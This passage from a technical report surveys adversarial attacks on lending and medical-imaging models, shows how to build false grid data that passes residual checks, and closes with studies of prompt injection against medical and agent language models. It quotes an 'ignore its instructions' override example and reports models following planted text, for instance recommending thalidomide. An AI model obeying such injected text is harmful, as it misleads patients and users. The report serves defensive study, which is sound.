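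They also conclude that robustness did not require worse performance on unaltered loans, but whether that holds depends on the measure. FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on these loans from 82.4% to 84.6% but lowered the share of defaults it caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. An undetected default usually costs a lender more than a rejected good loan.

The researchers allowed applicants to alter their income, debt-to-income ratio, credit-card balances, use of available credit, postcode and loan purpose, but kept the loan amount fixed. Zeng and colleagues instead treated the loan amount as changeable and credit-bureau records as fixed. Neither list is right for every lender. For example, an applicant can pay off a card before applying but can't edit the bureau's record of it.

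The limit on the size of the changes is questionable as well. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the gradient attacks change it by up to 0.1. The highest annual income in their data was $8.7 million, while the median was $64,000. They removed some implausible values, but unless that lowered the maximum income, a change of 0.1 would be about $870,000 a year.

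### The 2019 billing argument

Medical images attracted attention earlier because of a financial motive. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fooled three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma. The attacks worked with or without direct access to the model.

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) explained who might want to attack medical models. US insurers commonly pay doctors for each service, so doctors gain when claims are approved and insurers gain when they are rejected. Some doctors already chose billing codes to influence the insurers' software. One medical society advised doctors not to list metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It told them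 to list the component diseases instead, and every code on such a claim could be true.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagined how fraud against an insurer's image classifier might escalate. In their scenario, the insurer pays to remove a mole only if the classifier labels the photograph malignant. Dishonest doctors first submit photographs of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking that each image belongs to the right patient, the doctors instead add invisible noise to genuine photographs. In the researchers' demonstration, such noise changed a classifier's output for a harmless mole from benign, with over 99% confidence, to malignant, with 100% confidence.

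Finlayson and colleagues had found no sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, and they discussed whether to act early or wait until the uses of medical AI were clearer. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that adversarial inputs resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed measures might do more harm than good. Attacks and workarounds can be difficult to tell apart. Finlayson and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who words a record to stop a risk model from denying pain relief to a patient who needs it.

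Part of the 2019 forecast has come true. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes models that compare billing codes with medical records and flag suspicious claims. This makes a financial motive for altering images more plausible, but it isn't evidence that doctors do so.

### Recent results on medical images

Newer imaging models are still easy to fool in laboratories. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which very small changes to the images ($\varepsilon = 0.004$) reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one step on the 256-level grey scale of an ordinary image.

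In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied foundation models, which convert tissue images into numerical features that other software uses for diagnosis. Using one such model, UNI2-h, they optimised a single faint noise pattern to change each image's features as much as possible. They then added the same pattern to unseen images of nine tissue classes.

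Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. The pattern also reduced accuracy with models that weren't used to design it, from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath and from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2. On six tissue classes from another collection, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models. The attack doesn't control which wrong answer appears, so it is more useful for sabotage than for fraud that requires a particular diagnosis.

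Adversarial training can also help models that work with images. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Under a PGD attack, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models fell to about 25–26%. A model with adversarial training reached 84.45% under attack, compared with 91.47% on unaltered images.

Clinical relevance varies between experiments. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a model that helps choose scanner settings by detecting faint objects in scans of a phantom, an artificial test object. It reports misclassification rates of up to 75% after invisible changes, but this is weak evidence of how often an attacker could change a patient's diagnosis.

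*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) points out that an image can differ only slightly from a real X-ray and still not look like anything a patient's body could produce. The loan with an impossible instalment has the same problem, but there is no simple formula for checking whether a lung in an X-ray is plausible.

Unrealistic changes to an attacked image can help defenders detect the attack. *LatAtk* (2025) cites earlier research by Ma and colleagues, who found that medical images were easier to attack than everyday photographs, but that the altered images were easier to detect because the changes extended well outside the diseased area. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector that disturbs each image slightly and checks how the prediction changes. The paper claims unusually high detection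 rates and that the team could not craft an attack adapted to the detector. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that other attackers would also fail.

### Changes before and after capture

Most of these experiments alter a digital image after a scanner or camera has produced it, which gives the attacker exact control over every pixel. In a hospital, the attacker would need write access to the image archive, the network or the software that prepares images for the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggested computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the image when the device captures it. If the image later has a different hash, it has been altered. The check has to use the original file, because ordinary resizing also changes the hash.

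Someone could change what the camera records without access to any computer, by putting a patch on the skin or holding the camera at a chosen angle. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) notes that adversarial patches can resemble ordinary obstructions or scanner defects. A hash would not reveal such changes, because the camera recorded the scene faithfully.

A physical adversarial pattern must still work after the scene has been captured and processed for the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes how hard this is under realistic conditions. Distance and lighting change constantly for a self-driving car, but clinics standardise position and exposure, which the 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues identifies as an advantage for attackers. The difficulty also depends on the type of image. A patient who photographs a mole at home controls the whole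 scene, but someone targeting a hospital's chest X-ray classifier would need an object that absorbs X-rays, which the radiographer might notice.

### What repeated queries reveal

An attacker without a copy of the model may be able to send it many inputs, record the outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) describes this attack, known as model extraction. The attacker can then use the substitute to prepare adversarial inputs for the original model.

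Simple models need surprisingly few queries. A logistic regression with $n$ features calculates a probability $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each exact answer gives one equation for the $n+1$ unknown numbers $b, w_1, \dots, w_n$. Nine suitably chosen queries would therefore be enough to recover all the parameters of a model that predicts death in intensive care from eight features. Rounding the probabilities, or returning only "high" or "low", makes the attack harder. A borrower learns little from one refusal, but the operator of a website that requests thousands of loan quotes could learn much more. Gerhart and Iyangar recommend controlling access and limiting the number of queries.

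A model may still be vulnerable when an attack developed on a substitute for it fails. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* used a logistic regression as a substitute for several clinical models. The attack nearly reversed one breast-cancer model's ranking of patients but had no effect on two XGBoost models with adversarial training. The experiment cannot show whether those two models resisted the attack or the substitute resembled them too little to reveal their weaknesses.

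Queries can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, matters if everyone in that data had the same illness, because membership then discloses the diagnosis. Many models make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. To exploit this, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on data they control, compares each model's outputs on records that were and weren't in its training data, and uses the differences to train a classifier that guesses whether a record was in the real model's training data.

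The risk grows when a model memorises its training records. Suppose a model is right about 99% of those records but only 80% of new ones. An attacker guesses that a record was used in training if the model is right about it, and that it wasn't if the model is wrong. If half the records tested were used in training, the attacker is correct in $(0.99 + 0.20)/2 = 59.5\%$ of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models trained on small groups of patients are more likely to memorise their training records.

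In the audit experiment, however, membership guesses were right at most 52% of the time, both for intensive-care models trained on 57,839 records and for breast-cancer models trained on 455. The experiment therefore does not show the expected effect of small groups. The audit paper cites research showing that the standard shadow-model test underestimates leakage, so a hospital can't treat a result near 50% as proof of privacy.

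Model inversion infers information about a model's inputs from its outputs. If an attacker knows a borrower's credit score and every input except income, they can try different incomes until the model reproduces the score. Several incomes may give the same score, so the attacker may learn only a range.

The skills needed for these attacks are becoming cheaper. In the June 2026 audit experiment, two AI agents implemented four security tests, including the membership test, from a written specification. Both succeeded in all 18 of their runs, which cost an average of about $0.67 each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.44 for GPT-4.1. The agents had the model, patient data and pseudocode, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

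### When forgery or bribery is easier

Many attackers have no reason to use these methods, because they can simply enter a false code. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review, describes a patient who had only a tetanus booster, but the bill was for an office visit with a diagnosis of back pain, which the patient denied having.

Evidence from computer security supports the objection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacker who computed gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders usually can't see or query an intrusion detector, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. *You Don't Need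 Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks on models. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, and academics had carried out others without malice.

These findings are stronger evidence against the use of gradient-based attacks than against the use of adversarial inputs in general. The phishers who cropped and blurred images to evade a detector were using adversarial inputs without needing to calculate anything.

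Whether forgery is cheaper also depends on how often the attacker wants to succeed. Suppose it costs $K$ to copy a model and develop an attack, then $c_m$ for each successful case. Forging a document or bribing a clerk costs $c_f$ per case, including the expected cost of getting caught. The model attack is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{K}{c_f - c_m}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $c_f$ is greater than $c_m$. With illustrative values of $K$ = $20,000, $c_m$ = $20 and $c_f$ = $520, it becomes cheaper after 40 cases. The objection therefore holds for a borrower who wants one loan, but it may fail for a criminal group that wants hundreds.

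It also holds when a clerk can override the score, or when the model accepts a valuable field that nobody verifies, because the attacker can lie. It is weaker when the bank checks documents carefully but allows unlimited loan quotes, and when the attacker can get the desired result by choosing among true statements, as with the billing codes for metabolic syndrome.

Some defences work against both routes. For example, if the bank takes an applicant's income directly from a payroll or tax record, a forged payslip no longer helps. Income also becomes part of the set $I$ of features that the applicant cannot change, which leaves fewer ways to manipulate the model.

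## False measurements in power grids and other infrastructure

A grid operator can check meter readings against each other as well as against outside records, because the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. This makes false data injection harder than lying about income on a loan form, which a bank can check only against outside records. However, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that false readings can pass the operator's check perfectly if they are consistent with one another.

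### How an operator estimates the state of a grid

The state of a grid consists of the voltages at its buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Meters send power flows and other readings to a control centre, where software calculates the state that best fits the readings. Operators use this estimate to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and may raise another generator's output in advance.

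Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this calculation, the DC power flow model, in which the readings depend linearly on the state:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ contains the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown state variables and $e$ the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Operators normally have more readings than unknowns, so the software finds a weighted best fit:

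$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

The matrix $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then calculates the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings the estimated state would produce. If the size of the residual, $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, at least one reading is probably wrong. Engineers choose $\tau$ so that ordinary meter errors rarely cause an alarm.

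Suppose one state variable has a true value of 10. Two equally accurate meters measure it directly and a third measures twice its value, so $H = (1, 1, 2)$ and perfect readings would be (10, 10, 20). If an attacker changes only the first reading to 12, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1 \times 12 + 1 \times 10 + 2 \times 20}{1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{62}{6} \approx 10.33$$

The residuals are 1.67, −0.33 and −0.67, with an overall size of 1.83. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the operator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.22, so the alarm goes off. The software then removes the first reading, which has the largest residual, and the other two give an estimate of exactly 10.

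### False readings that leave no residual

The attacker can do better by changing all three readings. Let $a$ be the false amounts added to the readings and $c$ the error the attacker wants in the estimate. If the attacker chooses $a = Hc$, the new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate shifts by exactly $c$, but the residual stays the same. So if the genuine readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is.

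In the example, the attacker chooses $c = 2$ and adds $(2, 2, 4)$. The readings become $(12, 12, 24)$, exactly what the meters would show if the true state were 12, so the estimate is 12 and every residual is zero.

Before this result, engineers had developed methods for finding several related errors at once. Those methods also look for inconsistencies among the readings, so they miss a coordinated attack that keeps the readings consistent.

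An attacker can also exploit the threshold's tolerance for ordinary errors. If the other two meters gave perfect readings, the first reading could be wrong by up to 1.34 without triggering an alarm. That would shift the estimate by only 0.22, so an attacker limited to that meter could do little. The journal version of the paper (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) combines the two methods to increase the error an attacker can introduce.

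### What the attacker must know and control

An attacker needs to know $H$ and be able to falsify every reading that the chosen error affects, both of which are difficult. $H$ depends on the grid's layout, which changes with daily maintenance and equipment failures, and usually only the control centre knows the current layout. Many meters are inside guarded substations, though an attacker could instead alter their readings on the way to the estimator.

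An attacker may need to compromise only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard research models of grids with between 9 and 300 buses. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, introducing a specific error into one state variable required compromising only 10 meters in most cases, because the voltage at a bus directly affects only nearby readings. For example, a bus with three lines could affect ten meters: six at the ends of those lines, one that measures power entering the grid at that bus, and three that measure the same thing at the neighbouring buses.

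However, the attacker needs access to the right ten meters. An attacker with access to $k$ of the $m$ meters must find an error $c$ that leaves the other $m-k$ readings unchanged. A solution is guaranteed only when there are fewer unchanged readings than state variables. In the 300-bus model, an attacker who couldn't choose which meters to access would need more than 800 to guarantee a solution.

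Real power flows depend on the sine of the difference in voltage angle between two buses, but the linear DC model uses the difference itself. The error is about 0.2% at 0.1 radians and 4% at 0.5 radians. False readings calculated from the linear model may therefore leave a residual in a more accurate estimator. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks may have limited effect on large grids.

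A more accurate estimator doesn't rule out the attack. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, give the nonlinear version. If $h(x)$ is the set of readings that state $x$ would produce, the attacker adds

$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$$

In the linear model this reduces to $Hc$, which does not depend on the current state. In the nonlinear model the attacker also needs the current estimate $\hat{x}$ and has to recalculate the false readings as it changes.

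### When a learned model replaces or follows the estimator

A utility might train a neural network to estimate the state directly from the readings, which does not require calculating a residual. If the utility drops the residual test, an attacker no longer has to make the false readings consistent and may be able to mislead the network by changing a few readings. The utility should therefore keep the test even if the network is more accurate on ordinary data.

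According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, neural networks that incorporate the grid's equations can make state estimation more robust. But readings falsified with $a = Hc$ already satisfy those equations, so detecting them requires other information, such as how much power a district normally uses on a cold evening.

A learned model can also run after the estimator to look for attacks that the residual test misses. Zografopoulos and colleagues tested FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, on an image classifier and on a detector of false grid data. Small changes to the image soon gave the attack a high success rate against the classifier. Its success rate against the grid detector stayed low while the residual grew, so the residual test caught the false readings before many of them could fool the detector.

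More careful attacks can get past both the residual check and the detector. The attacker starts with false readings $Hc$ and adds a further change $Hd$ to fool the detector. The residual stays the same, but the error in the estimate is now $c + d$ instead of $c$. If the attacker wanted to hide an overloaded line, the readings that fool the detector might no longer hide enough of the overload. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks that fooled detectors more often generally preserved less of the original attack's effect.

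Other models use the readings to recommend actions. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that advises which customers to disconnect when an attacker makes a simulated 14-bus grid unstable. The choice matters because disconnecting the same bus stopped one attack and worsened another. About one in 20 of the disconnections the model labelled safe were unsafe. The model bases its advice on ten seconds of measurements, so a utility would also need to know how it performs when some of them are false.

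### From a weather feed to a failed restoration

Forecasting models often use data that no grid equation can check. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) studied an attacker who alters the weather data that a load forecaster receives from an outside supplier. The false forecast is then used to plan how to reconnect customers after a blackout, in a process similar to the utility workflow in this report.

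The attacker can send inputs to the forecaster and see its forecasts but does not know its parameters. The attacker raises and lowers each weather value slightly to learn which values affect the forecast most, then changes only those. The forecaster uses 72 hours of past data. With four weather variables, each step of the attack takes 576 queries, two for each of the 288 values. A utility could make this much harder by keeping its forecaster off the internet or limiting queries.

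The researchers simulated a standard 123-bus local network that faults had split into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generators. They planned the restoration with false forecasts for seven buses, then checked whether each stage of the plan would work with the true loads. Restoration failed in three of the four microgrids:

| Microgrid | Fewest altered weather values that caused failure | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
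|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no failure | none | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | third | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | third | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | second | 81.0% |

The 1.2% for microgrid 3 may be too low. Its load was 1,303 kilowatts before the failed stage and should have been 1,475 afterwards, so losing the whole stage would leave about 12% of the load without power.

In a run with eight altered values, the second-stage plan for microgrid 4 assumed a load of 2,822 kilowatts, 0.8% below the true load of 2,844. Most of the generators were solar panels or batteries that kept to their planned output, so a few others had to cover the 22-kilowatt gap, but limits on how quickly they could change their output prevented this. In the first stage, where those limits did not apply, the same microgrid covered a gap of 21 kilowatts.

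A plan that fails because of a 0.8% error is fragile even without an attack. Chao and colleagues assume the forecast is accurate before anyone tampers with it. If a real forecaster is often wrong by 1% or more, similar plans would often fail anyway, and the utility would need more spare generating capacity whether or not it expected an attack. The simulation also leaves out operators, who might respond to a small shortage by reconnecting fewer customers.

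The altered forecasts did not change the order in which the plan closed switches and reconnected customers, so an operator could not detect the problem by comparing its steps with those of a plan based on the correct forecast. The operator would have to compare the expected loads or test the plan with slightly higher loads.

Chao and colleagues also rank attacks by dividing the share of load left without power by the number of altered values. On this measure, their attack on microgrid 4 scored 0.203, while a standard attack that altered 72 values scored 0.012, even though the standard attack left slightly more load without power. The measure gives higher scores to attacks that are harder to spot. However, someone who controls the weather feed can probably change 72 values as easily as four, so a low score doesn't mean an attack is difficult to carry out.

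### False price forecasts in industrial plants

In demand response, a factory saves money by using more electricity when it is cheap. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, July 2026) tests what happens when an attacker manipulates the factory's price forecast. The study simulates plants that make copper, aluminium, chlorine or hydrogen, using prices from the German electricity market.

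The attacker knew everything about the forecasting model and altered its inputs, such as expected demand and wind and solar output. One attack made the forecast as wrong as possible. A second, "mirror" attack tried to make expensive hours look cheap and vice versa. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack's, but the mirror attack cost the plants more.

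For example, suppose a plant must run for two of four hours, when electricity will cost €40, €50, €90 and €100. It should choose the first two and pay €90 in total. If the forecast is €100 too high in every hour, the plant still chooses the first two and loses nothing. If the forecast is €75, €72, €68 and €65, no price is wrong by more than €35, but the plant chooses the last two hours and pays €190.

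The same holds for any plant with a fixed daily energy requirement. Let $P_t$ be the price in hour $t$ and $p_t$ the energy used. If the forecast adds the same amount $k$ to every price, the expected cost is

$$\sum_t (P_t + k)p_t = \sum_t P_t p_t + k\sum_t p_t$$

The last term is the same for every schedule, so it does not affect which schedule is cheapest. An assessor who measured only forecast errors would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

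Kortmann and Cramer judged that changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation would be hard for a person to see. Within that limit, all four plants kept more than 90% of their savings from demand response. Without an attack, the aluminium plant saved €305,000 in November 2024. The mirror attack cost it €16,800 at that limit. When the changes were five times as large, the attack cost it €401,500, and the plant would have been better off running at a constant rate.

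The researchers set the limit by their own judgement and did not test whether staff or software would notice the changes. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the model probably overstates the danger, but they also point out that a better-designed attack might cause higher costs than their simple mirror method.

These losses were modest compared with the failed restoration, largely because the price forecast affects which schedule looks cheapest but not which schedules the plant can safely run. The load forecast, by contrast, helps determine whether generation will match demand, so a small error can make the plan unworkable. An assessor should therefore record whether a model's output affects only a plan's cost or also its feasibility.

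### Consequences in other applications

Writing for a task force of the engineering association IEEE in August 2026, Zografopoulos and colleagues list how attacks on different models could affect a power system. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Use of the model | Possible consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Wrong generation schedules and reserves | Too few generators are ready for a cold evening |
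| Predicting maintenance | Unnecessary repairs or unexpected failures | A worn transformer appears healthy |
| Detecting cyberattacks | Missed attacks | An intruder's commands look normal |
| Automatic grid control | Unsafe or destabilising actions | Solar inverters push voltage the wrong way |
| Advising operators | Incorrect recommendations | An assistant suggests closing the wrong switch |
| Answering customers | Wrong bills or stolen credentials | A chatbot sends a customer to a fake login page |

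If someone falsely lowers the reported capacity of a power line, the grid's software will respond to congestion that does not exist by using more expensive generators, which raises prices. If someone falsely lowers the reported load on a line, the software may send more power through it and overheat it.

### Evidence from operating grids

All the attacks measured above were run in simulations. Some simulations used real data, such as German electricity prices, but no attack altered readings on an operating grid.

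Attackers have caused blackouts. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the coordinated intrusions into Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and mention repeated ransomware attacks on energy companies and serious vulnerabilities in widely used solar inverters. They do not describe any of these incidents as false data injection. Liu and colleagues noted a simpler kind of tampering in 2009, citing an online video that taught people how to alter household meters to reduce their bills.

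The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would not trigger the residual alarm. But many attackers may have easier options. An intruder who can get the current $H$ from a control centre might also be able to open circuit breakers directly. False readings are more useful to someone who wants to remain hidden or profit from false prices.

The effect on a real grid also depends on its operators. Liu and colleagues warned of catastrophic consequences in their 2009 paper, but added in the 2011 version that experienced operators may notice something wrong and that the effect depends on how operators use the estimate.

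### Defences at the sensors

**Protected meters.** If the attacker in the three-meter example cannot change the third reading, $2c$ must equal zero, so no hidden error is possible. In a larger grid, the protected readings alone must determine the whole state. This requires at least as many protected meters as state variables, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus model. A utility with a smaller budget could first protect the readings that affect its most important lines. Locks on the substation do not protect readings that someone can alter on their way to the control centre.

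The residual test needs redundant sensors. With only one meter for one state variable, every reading fits perfectly, so any false value passes. With each additional meter, the attacker has another reading to falsify, but the meter adds little protection if the same password or communication link controls them all. Some modern sensors measure voltage angles directly, using satellite signals to keep time. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that false satellite signals can corrupt those measurements, so even a large number of these sensors might share the same weakness.

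A physical-consistency check compares a reading with something outside the estimator, such as the effect of a recent command. If an operator opens a breaker but the reported flow on that line does not fall, either the breaker has failed to open or the reading is wrong. The same kind of check works outside electricity. For example, a water tank that receives 50 cubic metres an hour and supplies 30 should gain 20. If an attacker falsifies only the level sensor, its readings will not match the flow meters, but an attacker who controls the sensor and both meters can make the figures agree. Genuine disturbances can also look like attacks. In 2024, a grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand almost instantly in an unplanned event.

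Operators can also make small, unpredictable changes to the grid so that an attacker's copy of $H$ goes out of date. Suppose the third meter in the example now reads 2.2 times the state instead of twice. An attacker who still adds (2, 2, 4) leaves a residual of 0.22 instead of zero. This is still far below the alarm threshold of 1.22, which the attacker would exceed only by aiming for an error of more than about 11. Larger changes would expose smaller attacks but may make the grid more expensive to run.

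**Robust training.** Adversarial training can help forecasting models whose inputs can't be checked against grid equations. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasts in which it made models more robust but less accurate. That trade-off may be a poor one for restoration, where a 0.8% error was enough to make a plan fail. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that attackers can study a fixed model for a long time and adapt to its defences. A utility can also compare its weather data with a second supplier's records or its own thermometers. It can test each restoration plan with loads a few per cent above and below the forecast, which would also help with ordinary forecast errors.

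## Hidden instructions and false documents in language-model workflows

Text given to a language model can contain instructions, so someone who writes to the hospital or uploads a payslip to the bank may be able to direct what the model does. A false meter reading can make a forecasting model's predictions wrong, but it can't carry instructions.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

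In the hospital's record summariser, software joins the operator's instructions, the clinician's request and the patient's documents into one sequence of tokens. The model then predicts its output one token at a time from the whole sequence. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in documents. But this priority is a learned tendency that the model's design does not guarantee.

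Database engineers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately. If a program searches for a surname, the database treats whatever the user typed as a surname, even if it looks like a command. This doesn't work for the summariser, because its output has to depend on what the letter means. Genuine letters also contain many instructions, such as to stop a drug or repeat a scan in six weeks. The model should report these to the clinician and ignore any addressed to itself, but it can only tell them apart by their wording and context.

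*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, states that an agent can't tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and false content

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The attack is worth trying only if the model can access records that the user can't.

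An indirect injection comes from a third party, such as a patient whose message the summariser reads. A clinician who opens the message might still not notice the instructions, because attackers can hide them in invisible characters, metadata or images, as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains.

False content in a retrieval store misleads the model without giving it instructions. Suppose someone edits a manual that a utility's control-room assistant searches, raising a transformer's stated limit from 40 to 60 megawatts. The assistant, working as designed, finds the page and reports the false figure. A filter that looks for commands would not catch the edit, and a model that never followed planted instructions would still give the wrong answer. Unlike poisoned training data, the false page takes effect without retraining, and the utility can undo the change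 by correcting the page.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, compared attacks in the user's question with attacks in documents supplied to the model. Each answer was rated for harm from 0 to 4, with 2 or more counted as a successful attack and 3 or more as serious clinical harm. Without defences, attacks in the question succeeded 94.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and caused serious harm 86.6% of the time. Attacks in documents succeeded 59.4% of the time and caused serious harm 37.5% of the time. Against Mixtral 8x7B, 64.1% of attacks in documents succeeded but only 9.4% caused serious harm, so an attack success rate can be a poor guide to the danger to patients.

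The paper's introduction claims that attacks in documents do more harm, but its results show the opposite for every model. The comparison is uncertain because the paper tested the two kinds of attack on different sets of medical questions. Its experiments also gave the model a poisoned document every time, so they did not measure how often a search would find one.

### The *JAMA Network Open* study

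In the best-known clinical study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The team included researchers from Asan Medical Center and Inha University in South Korea.

Researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for advice. In the mildest, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. In the most dangerous, the attacker wanted it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Each conversation had six turns. In the attacked version, software added hidden text to the patient's message in the third turn. For the milder scenarios, this text adapted the recommendation to the patient's situation. For the most dangerous,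 it cited invented studies or guidelines.

The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. The models made that recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it in every attacked conversation, while Claude resisted in 6 of its 36, including all three about thalidomide.

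At the fifth turn, the patient asked whether the treatment was safe. The unsafe advice persisted at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%): 31 of 36 with Gemini, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Claude. Asking whether a treatment is safe therefore doesn't reliably lead to corrected advice.

The paper reports success rates of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice and 93.3% for the next level down, though its list of scenarios suggests that these figures were swapped. Either way, the models were about as easy to mislead when the advice was more dangerous.

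In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with three leading models, adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. In the fifth, Claude began to follow the planted text and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. Five runs per model show that the attack can work but are too few to estimate how often it does.

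Both experiments assume that the attacker can change the patient's message before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could often also change the reply on the patient's screen, regardless of which model produced it. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to planted text than of how likely a patient is to receive such advice. No clinician reviewed the advice, so the results apply more to public chatbots than to a hospital's summariser.

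### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced all six models, and the newest ones resist familiar attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

The Google DeepMind researchers then tested whether a stronger attacker could do better. Their attacker was a group of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for text that would work. In each of 100 test scenarios, the target model used software tools to carry out a user's request. The attacker controlled part of the last tool's reply and tried to make the model take an unrelated action. In one example, the model was booking a tutoring session, and the planted text led it to record someone's vital signs.

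Kurakin and colleagues found that a capable attacker could reliably succeed, even against models that had seemed robust. More capable attackers did better against every target. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, resisted very little despite scoring well on ordinary tests.

These results don't measure how often attacks would lead to harmful medical advice or stolen money. The unrelated actions were deliberately harmless, so a model's ability to recognize danger didn't help it refuse them. The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. But the experiment shows that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

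### The healthcare agent study

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes attacks on a complete application rather than a chatbot. The application writes medical reports from hospital records, including COVID-19 reports that use the patient's chest X-ray. All the patients were fictional. Kearns attacked the original application and a redesigned version, with five small models in each.

In the original design, a single agent had every tool, and the software built its prompt from data that passed through the user's browser. The redesign built the prompt on the server and divided the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. It also added an input filter and a fixed list of the tools each agent could call.

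Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran each attack once per model and version. The redesign closed the third route, so there were 500 runs in all.

| Route | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in X-ray records that the agent retrieves | 31% | 10% |
| Text typed into clinical fields | 42% | 25% |
| Request altered between the user's browser and the server | 59% | Route removed, so not tested |

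The third route succeeded most often and was the simplest to close. It depended on where the software built the prompt, so closing it required no change to the model.

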